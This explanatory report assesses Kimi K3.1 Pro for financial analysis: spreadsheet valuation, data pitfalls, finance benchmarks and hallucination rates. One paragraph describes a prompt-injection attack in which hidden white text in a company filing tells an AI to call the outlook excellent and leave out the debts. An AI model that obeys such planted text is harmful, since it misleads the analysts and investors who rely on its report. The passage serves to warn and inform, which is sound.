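To value the retailer, the agent estimates cash flows from the forecast and uses them to calculate a price. It may also compare the retailer with similar companies, which requires another round of database calls. Neither method corrects the growth rate, and a more elaborate valuation makes it harder for a reader to see that the result depends on the choice between 1,000 and 1,050.

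The last step is the report, which should give growth of 14.3%, mention the 20% that a reader might have seen elsewhere, and explain the delivery fees in a sentence. Kimi can produce it as a Word file, a PDF, slides or an interactive web page with a slider for testing an assumption, though for this retailer the slider is less useful than the sentence about delivery fees.

### Why the formulas have to be live

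Analysts usually forecast a company's cash for five or ten years and then estimate the value of everything after that in one step. This is the terminal value:

Terminal value = FCF × (1 + *g*) / (*r* − *g*)

FCF is the free cash flow in the last year of the forecast, which is the cash left after running costs and investment. *g* and *r* mean the same as in the manufacturer's valuation. Multiplying by (1 + *g*) gives the cash flow for the following year. The manufacturer's simpler formula didn't need this factor because *C* was already next year's cash.

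With FCF of 100 and *r* at 9%, growth of 3% gives a terminal value of 100 × 1.03 / 0.06, or 1,717. Growth of 4% gives 100 × 1.04 / 0.05, or 2,080. The extra percentage point raises the terminal value by 21%, mainly because it shrinks the denominator from 0.06 to 0.05.

A **sensitivity analysis** repeats the calculation for several assumptions:

| Return that investors demand | 2% growth | 3% growth | 4% growth |
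|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,700 | 2,060 | 2,600 |
| 9% | 1,457 | 1,717 | 2,080 |
| 10% | 1,275 | 1,471 | 1,733 |

The highest value is about twice the lowest, although a reasonable analyst might choose any of the assumptions in the table. An analyst therefore expects to change *g* and *r* many times, and the spreadsheet has to recalculate each time. If the assumptions are in cells B1 to B3, the terminal value should be a live formula such as `=B1*(1+B3)/(B2-B3)`. If the model instead enters the calculated number, 1,717, the file looks the same at delivery. But when the analyst later changes growth to 4%, the cell still shows 1,717, and the final valuation uses a number that is 363 too low.

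Likewise, if formulas connect the retailer's accounts to the forecast and the forecast to the valuation, an analyst who discovers the restatement can change revenue from 1,000 to 1,050 in one cell and get a corrected price. If the model has typed in the 20% instead, the analyst must find and correct every cell that depends on it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Docs & Kimi Sheets* describes a spreadsheet tool that can use functions to connect several sheets in one file. Users can preview the result and download it to continue in Excel. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Sheets use cases* includes a sample request for a discounted cash flow valuation, with the full process in Excel, sources for the data and reasons for the growth rates. Asking for reasons as well as sources is sensible because a source for past growth doesn't by itself justify a forecast.

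Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026), mostly at Columbia Business School, note that the leading AI companies now have agents that build entire spreadsheets from scratch. These agents are not yet reliable. On SpreadsheetBench 2, a test of spreadsheet work, K3 scored 34.8, and the other models in Moonshot's comparison scored between 28.1 and 34.7. K3.1 Pro may do better, but its users still have good reason to click on the cells and check them.

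### The Nvidia demonstration

K3.1 Pro's most detailed finance demonstration at the launch was a financial model of Nvidia. *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*, a very enthusiastic article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, describes it as an Excel workbook with linked formulas. Users can change the business drivers from one scenario to another, and a sensitivity analysis shows the effect on Nvidia's value. The article also claims that hard data supports every assumption.

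These are the right features for such a workbook. In September, Moonshot had described a similar workbook for a commercial space company, with adjustable assumptions and a table of comparable companies. Nvidia is also a useful choice because anyone can check the historical figures against the company's accounts on EDGAR.

However, 新智元 shows a picture of the workbook and doesn't link to the file. Readers can check that the layout looks professional and compare any legible figures with Nvidia's filings. They can't change an assumption to see whether the valuation updates, or look for cells that contain typed numbers instead of formulas. They also can't judge the claim about the assumptions without seeing the sources. The article omits the request, the number of attempts, and whether a person corrected the result.

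Nvidia is also one of the most closely studied companies in the world. K3's pretraining data probably contained many analyses of it, so the model may have had less to work out than it would for a small company. Some of Nvidia's figures are still easy to misread. Its financial year 2026 ended in January 2026, so most of it fell in calendar year 2025. The company also split each share into ten in June 2024, so a price of $1,200 before the split corresponds to $120 after it. With the file, an analyst could check both points in a few minutes.

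### Where the data can go wrong

An agent that misreads Nvidia's financial year can easily miss the error, because the resulting number looks plausible. It can also pick the wrong period in a third-quarter report, which usually gives results for both three and nine months. Taking the wrong column makes the figure about three times too large or too small. Units can produce even larger errors. Chinese sources often state money in units of 亿, or a hundred million, so $1,200 million appears as 12. If the model reads that as $12 million, revenue is a hundred times too small. An error this large is easy to see unless the figure is only one input to a long calculation.

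Stale data is harder to notice. The plugin in Kimi Code supplies live prices only during trading hours, and Moonshot tells users to ask for the closing price after that. A morning briefing might therefore accurately describe yesterday's market, which is fine if it gives the date. Databases also differ in whether they keep the figure a company first reported or replace it with the restated one. For the online retailer, one provider could return 1,000 and another 1,050, each correct under its own rules.

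New data can also mislead if only part of a calculation changes. One of Moonshot's sample requests for Kimi Work asks it to flag companies whose price-to-earnings ratio has moved more than 10% from its 90-day average. A share that has traded at $60 for three months, with earnings of $3 a share, has a ratio of 20. If the company then reports earnings of $4 a share, the ratio drops to 15 and Kimi flags a 25% move, although the price hasn't changed. The calculation is right, but a report would be wrong to present the move as a fall in the market.

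Sometimes the data exists but the user has no access to it. Kimi subscriptions cost from 49 to 699 yuan a month (about $7 to $104), and China Money Network notes that the level of data access depends on the plan. Moonshot also varies the plugins by region and reserves some for companies. An existing contract with the data provider may not help. S&P Global (2026) warns that access is separate from a login for Capital IQ, its main research service, though this warning is about its connection to ChatGPT. Two analysts could therefore make the same request and get different reports, one with figures from S&P Global and the other from a web search. The second report may be good, but it should make clear that the model had to use another source.

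The most worrying failure is **prompt injection**, an attack that hides hostile instructions in a document. A company, or somebody who has altered its file, could add instructions in white text on a white page for any AI system to call the outlook excellent and leave out the debts. A person wouldn't see the text, but the model would receive it in the same context window as the analyst's request, and it has no completely reliable way to distinguish material it should analyse from instructions it should follow.

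The damage hidden instructions can do depends on what the agent can access. Moonshot's data plugin in Kimi Code can only look up information, so an attacker can't use it to buy shares. Kimi Work can also operate a browser where the user is already signed in to other services, and with "Full access" it doesn't pause before sensitive steps. "Ask permission" lets the user stop an unexpected action, but it doesn't help them notice that the report has left out a paragraph on debt. Moonshot and a Chinese brokerage are developing a gateway that checks attachments and the content that tools return, but Moonshot hasn't published how often it catches hidden instructions.

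The model may not find all these errors itself before delivering the report. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 深度实测* (李娜, 2026), a hands-on test with tasks from debugging to 3D printing, found that the model had improved at carrying out work but still missed some problems when checking the result. The tasks were not financial, but an analyst would be unwise to assume that the model checks accounts more carefully than it checks code.

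## What the finance tests measured

Moonshot supports its claim of better financial research mainly with a score on one public test, OfficeQA Pro v2, and with gains on three tests it wrote itself. Reports of the launch also mention a second public test, FrontierFinance. OfficeQA Pro v2 gives the clearest result for K3.1 Pro, although its questions are about government accounts, not companies.

### OfficeQA Pro v2

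Databricks, a company that sells software for storing and analysing business data, made the OfficeQA Pro V2 test. The company's *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a collection of about 1,400 US Treasury PDFs, totalling 120,000 pages, that record what the federal government received and spent from 1793 to 2024. The test has 90 questions, each requiring evidence from 6.7 documents on average and 24 at most.

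In one easy question, the model must give John Jay's earnings as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793 and the numbers of the warrants used to pay him. It has to find the right page, work out that "do." stands for "ditto", and add up only the July and November payments. A harder task is to forecast the combined spending of five government agencies, using eight years of reports and a prescribed statistical method.

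One of the medium questions is closer to an analyst's work. It asks for the average annual increase in Medicare spending from 1990 to 1994, which the model must calculate by fitting a straight line to the five annual figures. The Treasury later revised some of them, and the answer depends on using the revised figures, as with the invented manufacturer's restated revenue. For five consecutive years with spending *y*₁ to *y*₅, the slope of the line is:

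Slope = (−2*y*₁ − *y*₂ + *y*₄ + 2*y*₅) / 10

If spending rose steadily from $100,000 million to $140,000 million, the correct answer would be $10,000 million a year. A model that used an unrevised figure of $140,500 million for the last year would answer $10,100 million. That is only 1% off, but it would score zero because Databricks accepts only exact matches. The same mistake in the middle year wouldn't change the answer, because *y*₃ isn't in the formula.

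AI agents wrote the questions, other agents tried to solve them independently, and people reviewed the questions that passed this check. This process produces questions with a single clear answer, which makes the scoring reliable but the questions less ambiguous than those in real work. For example, a fund manager who asks how fast a business is growing rarely specifies which regression to use.

The harness has a large effect on the results. Databricks ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic in those companies' harnesses and then in its own product, Genie, which also converts the PDFs into clean text beforehand. The average score rose from 37.5% to 52.8%. In Anthropic's harness, Claude Fable 5 repeatedly got stuck while reading the documents, and an attempt cost $37.36 on average. In Genie, it scored 14.4 points higher at about a ninth of the cost. Databricks has an interest in showing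 that Genie helps, but unreadable scans could plausibly have held the models back.

Moonshot reports 64.4 for K3.1 Pro, 62.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen points out that Moonshot combined results from its own tests with scores that others had reported, and that the harnesses and conditions differed. 邹 reports that the company calls 64.4 the best result so far. According to Databricks, the previous high was 63.3%, scored by the winning team in a competition where 11 academic teams built agents for these questions.

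### Is a lead of two questions meaningful?

On a test with 90 questions, 64.4% is 58 correct answers, 62.2% is 56 and 54.4% is 49. K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by two questions and the competition's winning team by one. All three of Moonshot's scores are whole numbers of questions, which suggests that each comes from a single run, because an average over several runs would usually include a fraction.

Ninety questions are a small sample of everything that someone could ask about the Treasury's accounts. The **standard error** estimates how much a score would typically vary if Databricks had drawn a different sample of the same kind. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* questions, it is:

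Standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error is √(0.644 × 0.356 / 90), or about 5.0 percentage points, for K3.1 Pro and 5.1 for Opus 5.5. If the two models had answered separate sets of 90 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(5.0² + 5.1²), or about 7.2 points, more than three times the 2.2-point lead.

But they answered the same questions, which allows a sharper comparison. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. If K3.1 Pro alone was right on *b* questions and its rival alone on *c*, the standard error of the lead is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*. The fewer the disagreements, the smaller the error. The total scores fix *b* − *c* but not *b* and *c* themselves, so the splits in this table are invented:

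| Rival | Only K3.1 Pro right | Only the rival right | Lead in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, few disagreements | 6 | 4 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, many disagreements | 21 | 19 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, few disagreements | 12 | 3 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, many disagreements | 25 | 16 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

K3.1 Pro's lead over Opus 5.5 on this test is too small to tell the two models apart, even when their answers are compared question by question. In the best case for K3.1 Pro, the models disagreed on only two questions and it won both. If the models were equally good, one of them would still win both half the time.

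K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra may be real, depending on how many questions only one of the two models answered correctly. If K3.1 Pro alone got 12 right and Astra alone got 3, a result at least that lopsided would come up by chance only about one time in 28. A split of 25 to 16 would be unremarkable. A list of which questions each model answered correctly would show the actual split without another run.

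None of these calculations account for differences in harness. If Moonshot took a rival's score from a test run with a weaker harness, the comparison could be off by more than 10 points, no matter how many questions the test had.

### Why K3's 63.3 is not the starting point

K3 scored 63.3 on the earlier version, OfficeQA Pro. Because the two versions differ, the gap of about one point between this score and 64.4 doesn't show how much K3's months of further training improved it.

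The two versions have different questions and different documents. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* describes the original set of 246 questions, of which OfficeQA Pro is a difficult subset. Human annotators wrote the original questions by hand from another Treasury publication, the Treasury Bulletin, and each question typically needed about two documents. People who tried a sample spent 50 minutes per question on average, mostly looking for the information. Databricks made v2 partly to find out whether progress on the first version would carry over to unfamiliar documents.

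K3.1 Pro's one-point gain over K3 is a poor measure of improvement, because K3 was scored on the earlier version of the test and K3.1 Pro on v2, which appears to be harder. In Moonshot AI's table for K3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.2 on the earlier version, almost the same as K3. Databricks measured 33.3% for it on v2, also in OpenAI's Codex harness. If K3 had dropped by as much, it would have scored about 33 on v2, and K3.1 Pro's gain would be 31 points. That isn't a good estimate either, since two different companies ran the tests.

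Results on the earlier version also vary between testers. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50% for GPT-5.5 on OfficeQA Pro. Moonshot's table gives the same model 60.9, in a test where the agent received every PDF as images without machine-readable text. Measuring the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro would require running both models on v2 in the same harness.

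Some news reports don't distinguish between the two versions. 新智元, for example, credits K3.1 Pro with the best result on "OfficeQA Pro", without the "v2". Claude Fable 5 had already scored 69.9 on the original OfficeQA Pro.

### FrontierFinance

FrontierFinance is much closer to what an equity analyst does. Samaya AI, which sells an AI research system to investors, released it in August 2026. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes 220 questions written by former analysts and investment bankers, covering six kinds of work, from screening the market for ideas to following a company's results.

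The questions vary widely in difficulty. One asks how many people US Steel employs. Another asks what four American electricity companies have said about growth in demand over the past year. The hardest example asks for a list of large biotech companies with late-stage trial results due in 2025, ranked by how far analysts disagree about their share prices, followed by an analysis of the top-ranked company's price swings and institutional shareholders. The experts wrote a rubric for each question, with 11,543 criteria in total. Three language models judge whether an answer satisfies each criterion, and the majority decides.

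A question's score is the share of its criteria that the answer satisfies, and the final score is the average of the question scores. A criterion therefore counts for less when its question has more of them. The US Steel question has 7 criteria and the biotech question has 300, so missing one criterion lowers the final score about 43 times as much on the first as on the second.

All systems could use only public data. Samaya tested general models with their built-in web search and in an open-source harness with tools for company filings, share prices and calculations. It ran its own system in a separate harness with custom models and search engines. That system led in the August paper with 56.0%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 49.2%. K3 scored 46.4%, the best result of any open-weight model. The highest scores were only 33% on screening for ideas and 39% on questions about whole industries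 and economies.

Samaya had an advantage on its own test. It selected the 220 questions from more than 4,500 that its experts had written, and it keeps the rest to develop its own products. A team that works with thousands of similar rubrics learns what the experts look for in an answer, even if it never trains on the published rubrics.

Reports of the October launch placed K3.1 Pro second on FrontierFinance, while some Chinese press reports said it had beaten the leading closed models on both public finance tests. These accounts could both be true if Samaya's specialised system came first and K3.1 Pro beat every general closed model in the comparison. That is plausible, since K3 was only 2.8 points behind Claude Fable 5 in August. But if a newer closed model had taken first place by October, the Chinese reports were wrong about FrontierFinance. They were right about the total scores on OfficeQA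 Pro v2, where K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by two questions.

### Faults in the answer keys

A high rank on FrontierFinance means less if the rubrics are wrong. The most thorough criticism is theagenticanalyst's *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, written by a former hedge fund analyst who now competes with Samaya. The analyst read all 220 questions and answer keys and found faults in 163 of the keys. In 75 of those keys, the faults were bad enough to make a correct answer fail.

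Some of the examples are hard to defend. A question about the brewer Molson Coors asks for sales volume by brand and region, but 52 of the 53 essential data criteria are about revenue. Another asks for the "top 10" quantum computing companies without saying what "top" means, and the answer key accepts only one list. For a question about Norwegian Cruise Line, 191 of 199 criteria reproduce one analyst's debt model, including its arbitrary assumptions, so a different but equally sensible financial model would fail nearly all of them.

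The auditor is a competitor with a motive to find faults, so it had two AI models check 73 of the suspect keys, mixed with 20 unlabeled keys that had seemed sound. Neither model was told which keys were suspect. Both found problems in 67 of the 73 and in only 5 of the 20. They agreed much less about severity. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 54 of the 73 as keys that would make a correct answer fail, and Claude Opus 5 flagged 29. The check strongly supports the claim that many keys contain errors, but the number that would make a correct answer fail is uncertain.

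The audit also found that every system scored worse in the categories with more faulty answer keys. The faults may have lowered the scores. But open questions such as "which companies are exposed to robotics?" are harder to answer, and complete keys for them are harder to write, so difficulty alone could produce the same pattern.

Each question also has a date, and the model should answer as of that date. Some questions are from 2024, but the harness gives the model a current date of March 2026 and lets it search the live web. One question from September 2024 is about how markets would react to each possible outcome of that year's US election. A model that searches in 2026 can find out who won and how the markets reacted.

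These faults affect every model, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro. K3's 46.4% doesn't mean that it failed more than half of the work. But the leaderboard reports only one run for each system, and with 220 questions the standard error of a score near 50% can be as high as 3.4 points, so second and third place could easily swap in another run.

### Moonshot's internal tests

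邹 reports that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 in the three internal tests, by 14% in financial modelling, 20% in financial research and "about 4.2 times" in running a simulated business. The report doesn't give the scores behind these figures.

The gains are almost certainly relative, not percentage points. Chinese has a separate word for percentage points, which 邹 doesn't use here, and "4.2 times" can only be a ratio. If K3 scored 35 on the modelling test, a relative gain of 14% would take it to about 40, while a gain of 14 points would take it to 49.

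The third figure is ambiguous even as a ratio. The Chinese phrase can mean that the result rose to 4.2 times its old level or, read literally, by 4.2 times, which would make it 5.2 times as high. If the test has a maximum of 100, K3 can't have scored more than about 24. It would then have been very bad at the task, and a large multiple would be fairly easy to achieve. If the score is the money that the simulated business makes, there is no maximum, and a few better decisions early on could multiply the final sum. In either case, running a business isn't financial research, so this result is the least relevant of the three to an analyst's work, even though it looks the most impressive.

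The other two gains are respectable. Both are larger than K3.1 Pro's 9.4% relative gain on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks. This is only weak evidence that finance improved at least as much as coding, because relative gains depend on the starting point. A 4-point rise from 20 and a 15-point rise from 75 are both gains of 20%.

As far as is publicly known, Moonshot has not released the test tasks, so outsiders can't tell what earns points or how closely the tests resemble the training tasks. If a company trains a model to build spreadsheets with a certain layout and then tests it on similar ones, the measured gain will be real but may not carry over to a bank's own templates. This can happen without any cheating if the people who wrote the tests and the people who wrote the training tasks have the same idea of a good spreadsheet.

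### The earlier baseline from Vals AI

The best independent evidence about K3 comes from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) describes version 2 of a test with 927 questions based on American company filings. Vals AI publishes 27 of the questions, licenses 450 to customers and keeps the other 450 secret for the official scores. It runs every model three times in the same harness, with six tools for finding and reading filings, searching the web, looking up share prices and calculating. A model has two hours for each question.

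One question asks whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing one. Insurers owe rebates when they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the plan. In 2020 Centene spent $86,264 million of its $100,055 million in premiums on medical care, or 86.2%. In 2025 the share was 91.9%. The company as a whole was therefore above the minimum in both years, and closer to owing a rebate in 2020. But its accounts also show a 2020 total of $103,800 million, which includes revenue from services. A model that divides by this total gets 83.1%, below the 85% minimum, and may wrongly conclude that Centene owed a rebate.

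The scoring is designed to penalize such errors. Every question has several weighted checks, some of them "dealbreakers". An answer loses a few points for missing a minor detail but gets zero if it fails a dealbreaker, however good the rest is. This is harsher than FrontierFinance's scoring and probably closer to how an investor would judge a report that gets the profit wrong.

Moonshot's table for K3 lists the model's score as 54.4, citing Vals AI. By 29 October the Vals AI page listed 53.11, though the other models in Moonshot's table had the same scores as before, apart from rounding. The 1.3-point difference moves K3 from 29th to 36th among 81 models because many of the scores are close together. The test has 450 questions, so the standard error is at most about 2.4 points. That is less than half the standard error for OfficeQA Pro v2, but more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

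K3.1 Pro isn't among the 81. Vals AI has replaced the test with version 2.1 and no longer runs version 2 on new models, so a direct comparison with K3's 53.11 is unlikely to appear there. Comparing the two models on version 2.1 would require a new K3 score, because a model's score can differ between versions. Moonshot's older K2.6 scored 57.8% on the Finance Agent test in April (Vals AI, 2026) and 44.9% on version 2.

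In the same ranking, a small model called Ling 3.0 Flash scored 30.3%. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, a finance version judging by its name, scored 54.9%, slightly more than K3. Training for finance can apparently raise scores on such tests a lot, at least when the original model is weak. It may help less on work that differs from the test.

CorpFin v2, another Vals AI test, covers long corporate loan agreements. K3 scored 71.6 on it, up from the 68.2 K2.6 scored in April and almost level with Claude Fable 5 at 71.8. K3 was already close to the best models at reading difficult documents and, with 34.8 on SpreadsheetBench 2, about as bad as they were at spreadsheets. If K3.1 Pro is a much better tool for analysts than K3, most of the improvement should be in spreadsheet work. The only published figure for that is the 14% gain on the internal modelling test.

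Outside testers have begun to run K3.1 Pro on non-financial work, with mixed results. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists a score of 16.7% for K3.1 Pro on a 60-task test of engineering judgement, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models earn points on the test for spotting hidden risks and for recognising when a technically correct solution is the wrong one, which analysts also need to do.

### Which steps of the work the tests cover

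The five steps of financial research have received very unequal attention.

| Step | Tests that cover it | Finance results for K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Find the filings and data | OfficeQA Pro v2, FrontierFinance, Finance Agent v2 | 64.4 on OfficeQA Pro v2; reportedly second on FrontierFinance |
| Reconcile the figures | OfficeQA Pro v2, Finance Agent v2 | 64.4 on OfficeQA Pro v2 |
| Build a financial model | SpreadsheetBench 2, Finance Agent v2 (calculations only), Moonshot's modelling test | 14% better than K3 on Moonshot's test |
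| Judge value | None, except for calculations from given assumptions | None |
| Write the report | FrontierFinance, in part; perhaps Moonshot's research test | Reportedly second on FrontierFinance; 20% better than K3 on Moonshot's test |

The evidence is strongest on how well K3.1 Pro finds and reconciles figures, though the documents are mostly American. The public tests show little about how well it reads a Chinese company's annual report, which is a strange gap for a Chinese model with mainly Chinese data partners.

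AI models do worst at building financial models. In Finance Agent v2, the best score is 34.5% for financial modelling, compared with 84.8% for questions about analysing earnings. Even the financial modelling category tests only part of the work, because its harness has a calculator but no spreadsheet. An AI model can therefore pass without producing a workbook whose formulas still work after the analyst changes an assumption.

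No public test measures how well a model judges what a company is worth. One valuation question in Finance Agent v2 is whether the fashion company Ralph Lauren could justify buying its struggling rival Capri, but the question gives the savings, profit margins and valuation assumptions to use because Vals AI wants a single correct answer. FrontierFinance excludes forecasts. These choices make the scoring more reliable but remove the part of the work in which an analyst decides whether 8% or 9% is the right return to demand. Experienced investors could instead compare valuations without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. That would be slow and expensive, and the investors would often disagree.

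FrontierFinance measures only part of report writing. Its rubrics list the facts a good answer should contain, and a model earns points for including them, but there is no general deduction for other statements, even false ones. A report with 40 of the required facts gets the same score even if it also contains three invented figures. To an investor who relied on one of those figures, the error would matter more than the 40 correct facts.

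## How often it gets facts wrong

Moonshot measured false statements separately, in an internal stress test called Kimi Hallu Bench Hard. "Hallu" is short for **hallucination**, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. 邹 reports that 23.4% of K3's individual factual statements on this test were wrong, compared with 8.3% of K3.1 Pro's.

According to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a column on a Chinese news portal, Moonshot asked the model difficult questions designed to induce errors, split each answer into single claims and counted the false ones. If an answer states an online retailer's revenue, growth and currency, and only the growth is wrong, the error rate is one in three.

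Measuring the share of statements that are wrong is a sensible way to score long answers, but it gives a wrong currency and a slightly wrong founding date the same weight. The rate also depends on how much else the model writes. Four errors in 20 statements is a 20% error rate, which falls to 10% if the model adds 20 obviously true statements.

Neither 邹 nor 字母榜 says how many questions the test had, what subjects they covered, whether the model could search the web, or who judged the claims. For comparison, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 950 starting questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge searches the web for evidence. The test continues over several turns of conversation because an early mistake tends to lead to more. Similar detail about Moonshot's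 test would let outsiders tell, for instance, whether a true statement with a false citation counts as an error.

Part of the improvement could also come from how Moonshot chose the questions. If it picked ones that K3 had answered badly, K3's error rate on them would be unusually high, and a new model that was no better overall would still tend to score better. The fall from 23.4% to 8.3% is probably too large for this to explain all of it, especially as 字母榜 reports that Moonshot worked specifically on factual accuracy.

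中财网's *Kimi K3.1 Pro发布引爆AI应用链 月之暗面成国产大模型落地先锋* (2026), an item on a Chinese finance site, wrongly reported that the error rate in financial research had fallen to 8.3%. Neither 邹 nor 字母榜 describes the questions as financial. 邹 gives the figure under factual accuracy, right after the finance results and in the same paragraph, which may be how the two got merged.

The rate for financial research could be lower, because an analyst's agent can open the filings and most of its statements don't answer trick questions. It could also be higher, because a company report is full of exact figures, each with a period and a unit that the model can get wrong. K3.1 Pro's score of 58.6 on FrontierFinance, which 字母榜 also reports, doesn't show which is true, because the test has no general deduction for false statements.

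### From single statements to a whole report

If a share *e* of statements is wrong, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* statements in a report are right is:

P(no errors) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a short report with 20 factual statements has about an 18% chance (0.917²⁰) of being error-free at K3.1 Pro's accuracy rate, compared with about 0.5% (0.766²⁰) at K3's. The expected number of errors falls from 4.7 with K3 to 1.7 with K3.1 Pro.

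| Share of statements that are wrong | 20 statements all right | 100 statements all right |
|---|---|---|
| 23.4% (K3 on Moonshot's test) | 0.5% | almost never |
| 8.3% (K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test) | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

Most reports can therefore still contain an error even after the error rate per statement falls sharply. That rate would have to be about 3.4% for half of all 20-statement reports to be free of errors.

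Ordinary reports should do better than the second row suggests, because most of their statements are easy. In a hypothetical report where two of the 20 statements are as hard as Moonshot's questions and the model has only a 0.5% chance of getting each of the other 18 wrong, the chance of no errors is 0.917² × 0.995¹⁸, or about 77%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the two hard statements. A reviewer with little time should check hard statements first, such as a restated figure or an unusual definition of profit.

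The assumption that errors are independent also fails, particularly in a financial model. If the agent misses the retailer's restatement, that one wrong input produces nine wrong results: the growth rate, three years of forecast revenue, three years of profit, the terminal value and the share price.

When errors are linked, more reports have no errors, but the rest have many more. For example, the 20 statements might form four groups of five, with each group depending on one input, so that its statements are either all right or all wrong. At an 8.3% error rate, about 71% of reports would then have no errors (0.917⁴), compared with 18% if errors were independent. The other 29% would each have at least five. The average number of errors per report is the same in both cases, so a bank can't tell from the per-statement rate whether to expect a few errors in most reports or many errors in fewer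 reports.

### What outsiders have measured

The main outside measurement of K3's false answers comes from a test by Artificial Analysis. The original version, *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions in six fields, including business and law. A language model generated the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. They test what a model can recall, and a model may decline to answer.

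The definition of the test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as:

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong. The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

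Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's benchmarks and hallucinations* reports that K3's hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for the older K2.6. Its accuracy also rose, from 33% to 46%. These figures imply that K2.6 gave about 26 wrong answers per 100 questions (39% of the 67 it didn't answer correctly) and K3 gave about 28 (51% of 54).

| For every 100 questions | K2.6 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 46 |
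| Wrong | about 26 | about 28 |
| Partly right or not attempted | about 41 | about 26 |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Net score | +6 | +18 |

K3 gave 13 more correct answers per 100 questions and only one or two more wrong ones. Its net score rose because the formula gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and K3 added many more right answers than wrong ones. Kili Technology incorrectly attributes the rise to a formula that rewards gains in accuracy more than it penalizes hallucinations. Leaving aside partly right answers, the share of answers that were wrong fell from about 44% to 37%.

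K3's 51% hallucination rate shows a real weakness. When K3 didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time instead of declining, and a wrong revenue figure looks just like a right one. But the rate alone is a poor guide. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the benchmark with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate is still over 50%, because the rate is calculated only from the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name.

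The 51% for K3 and 8.3% for K3.1 Pro that 字母榜 cites as evidence of a fix come from different tests with different formulas. K3 scored 23.4% on the test that produced the 8.3%. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, which includes AA-Omniscience among its ten tests, but the combined score doesn't show how many false answers the model gave. In October, the company also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. K3 and K3.1 Pro can be compared fairly only on the same version of a test.

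There is little sign that developers inflate their results by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Answering more or abstaining more

A model that is unsure of the retailer's revenue can guess or admit that it doesn't know. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *k* points and declining earns nothing, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if:

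*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

On a test that counts only correct answers, *k* is zero, so guessing can only help the score. Under the net score, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. An analyst might consider a wrong figure nine times as bad as a blank, which makes the threshold 90%. A model trained to do well on the first kind of test will therefore guess far too often for the analyst.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports Artificial Analysis' finding that accuracy correlates strongly with model size but the hallucination rate does not. Strong models can reach similar net scores in different ways. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first because it gave few false answers, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next mainly because they answered more questions correctly.

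Post-training can teach a model when to decline, so K3.1 Pro's further training could well have reduced false answers without adding knowledge. It could also have made the model less willing to answer. Moonshot's per-statement error rate can't separate these two effects, because a statement the model leaves out doesn't count as an error. For example, a report on the retailer that never mentions growth contains no false statements about growth, but it isn't very useful. Separating the effects would require the number of correct statements each model made on the same questions, which is missing.

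Abstaining is also harder in a spreadsheet than in a chat. If the agent leaves an unknown cost blank, Excel treats the cell as zero when it adds up the column, and profit comes out too high. The agent should instead enter the error value #N/A, which spreads to every ordinary formula that uses the cell. The result looks broken, but the analyst can see that something is missing.

### Checks that catch errors

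Some checks are mechanical. A person or program can follow a link to the source and compare a figure with the filing. Rerunning the calculation in code catches faulty arithmetic. Totals should also match, so the revenues of the retailer's divisions should add up to its total revenue, and its assets should equal its liabilities plus shareholders' equity.

Suppose the three divisions had revenue of $700 million, $350 million and $150 million, which adds up to the reported $1,200 million. If the agent enters 530 instead of 350, the total becomes $1,380 million, and the difference of 180 is divisible by nine. Swapping two digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, and bookkeepers have long used this to find such mistakes.

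| Error in the retailer's report | Source link | Recalculation | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One division's revenue entered as 530 instead of 350 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Growth from 1,000 to 1,200 given as 25% | No | Yes | No |
| All amounts a hundred times too small | Yes | No | No |
| Last year's revenue excludes delivery fees, this year's includes them | No | No | No |
| Discount rate too low for a risky company | No | No | No |

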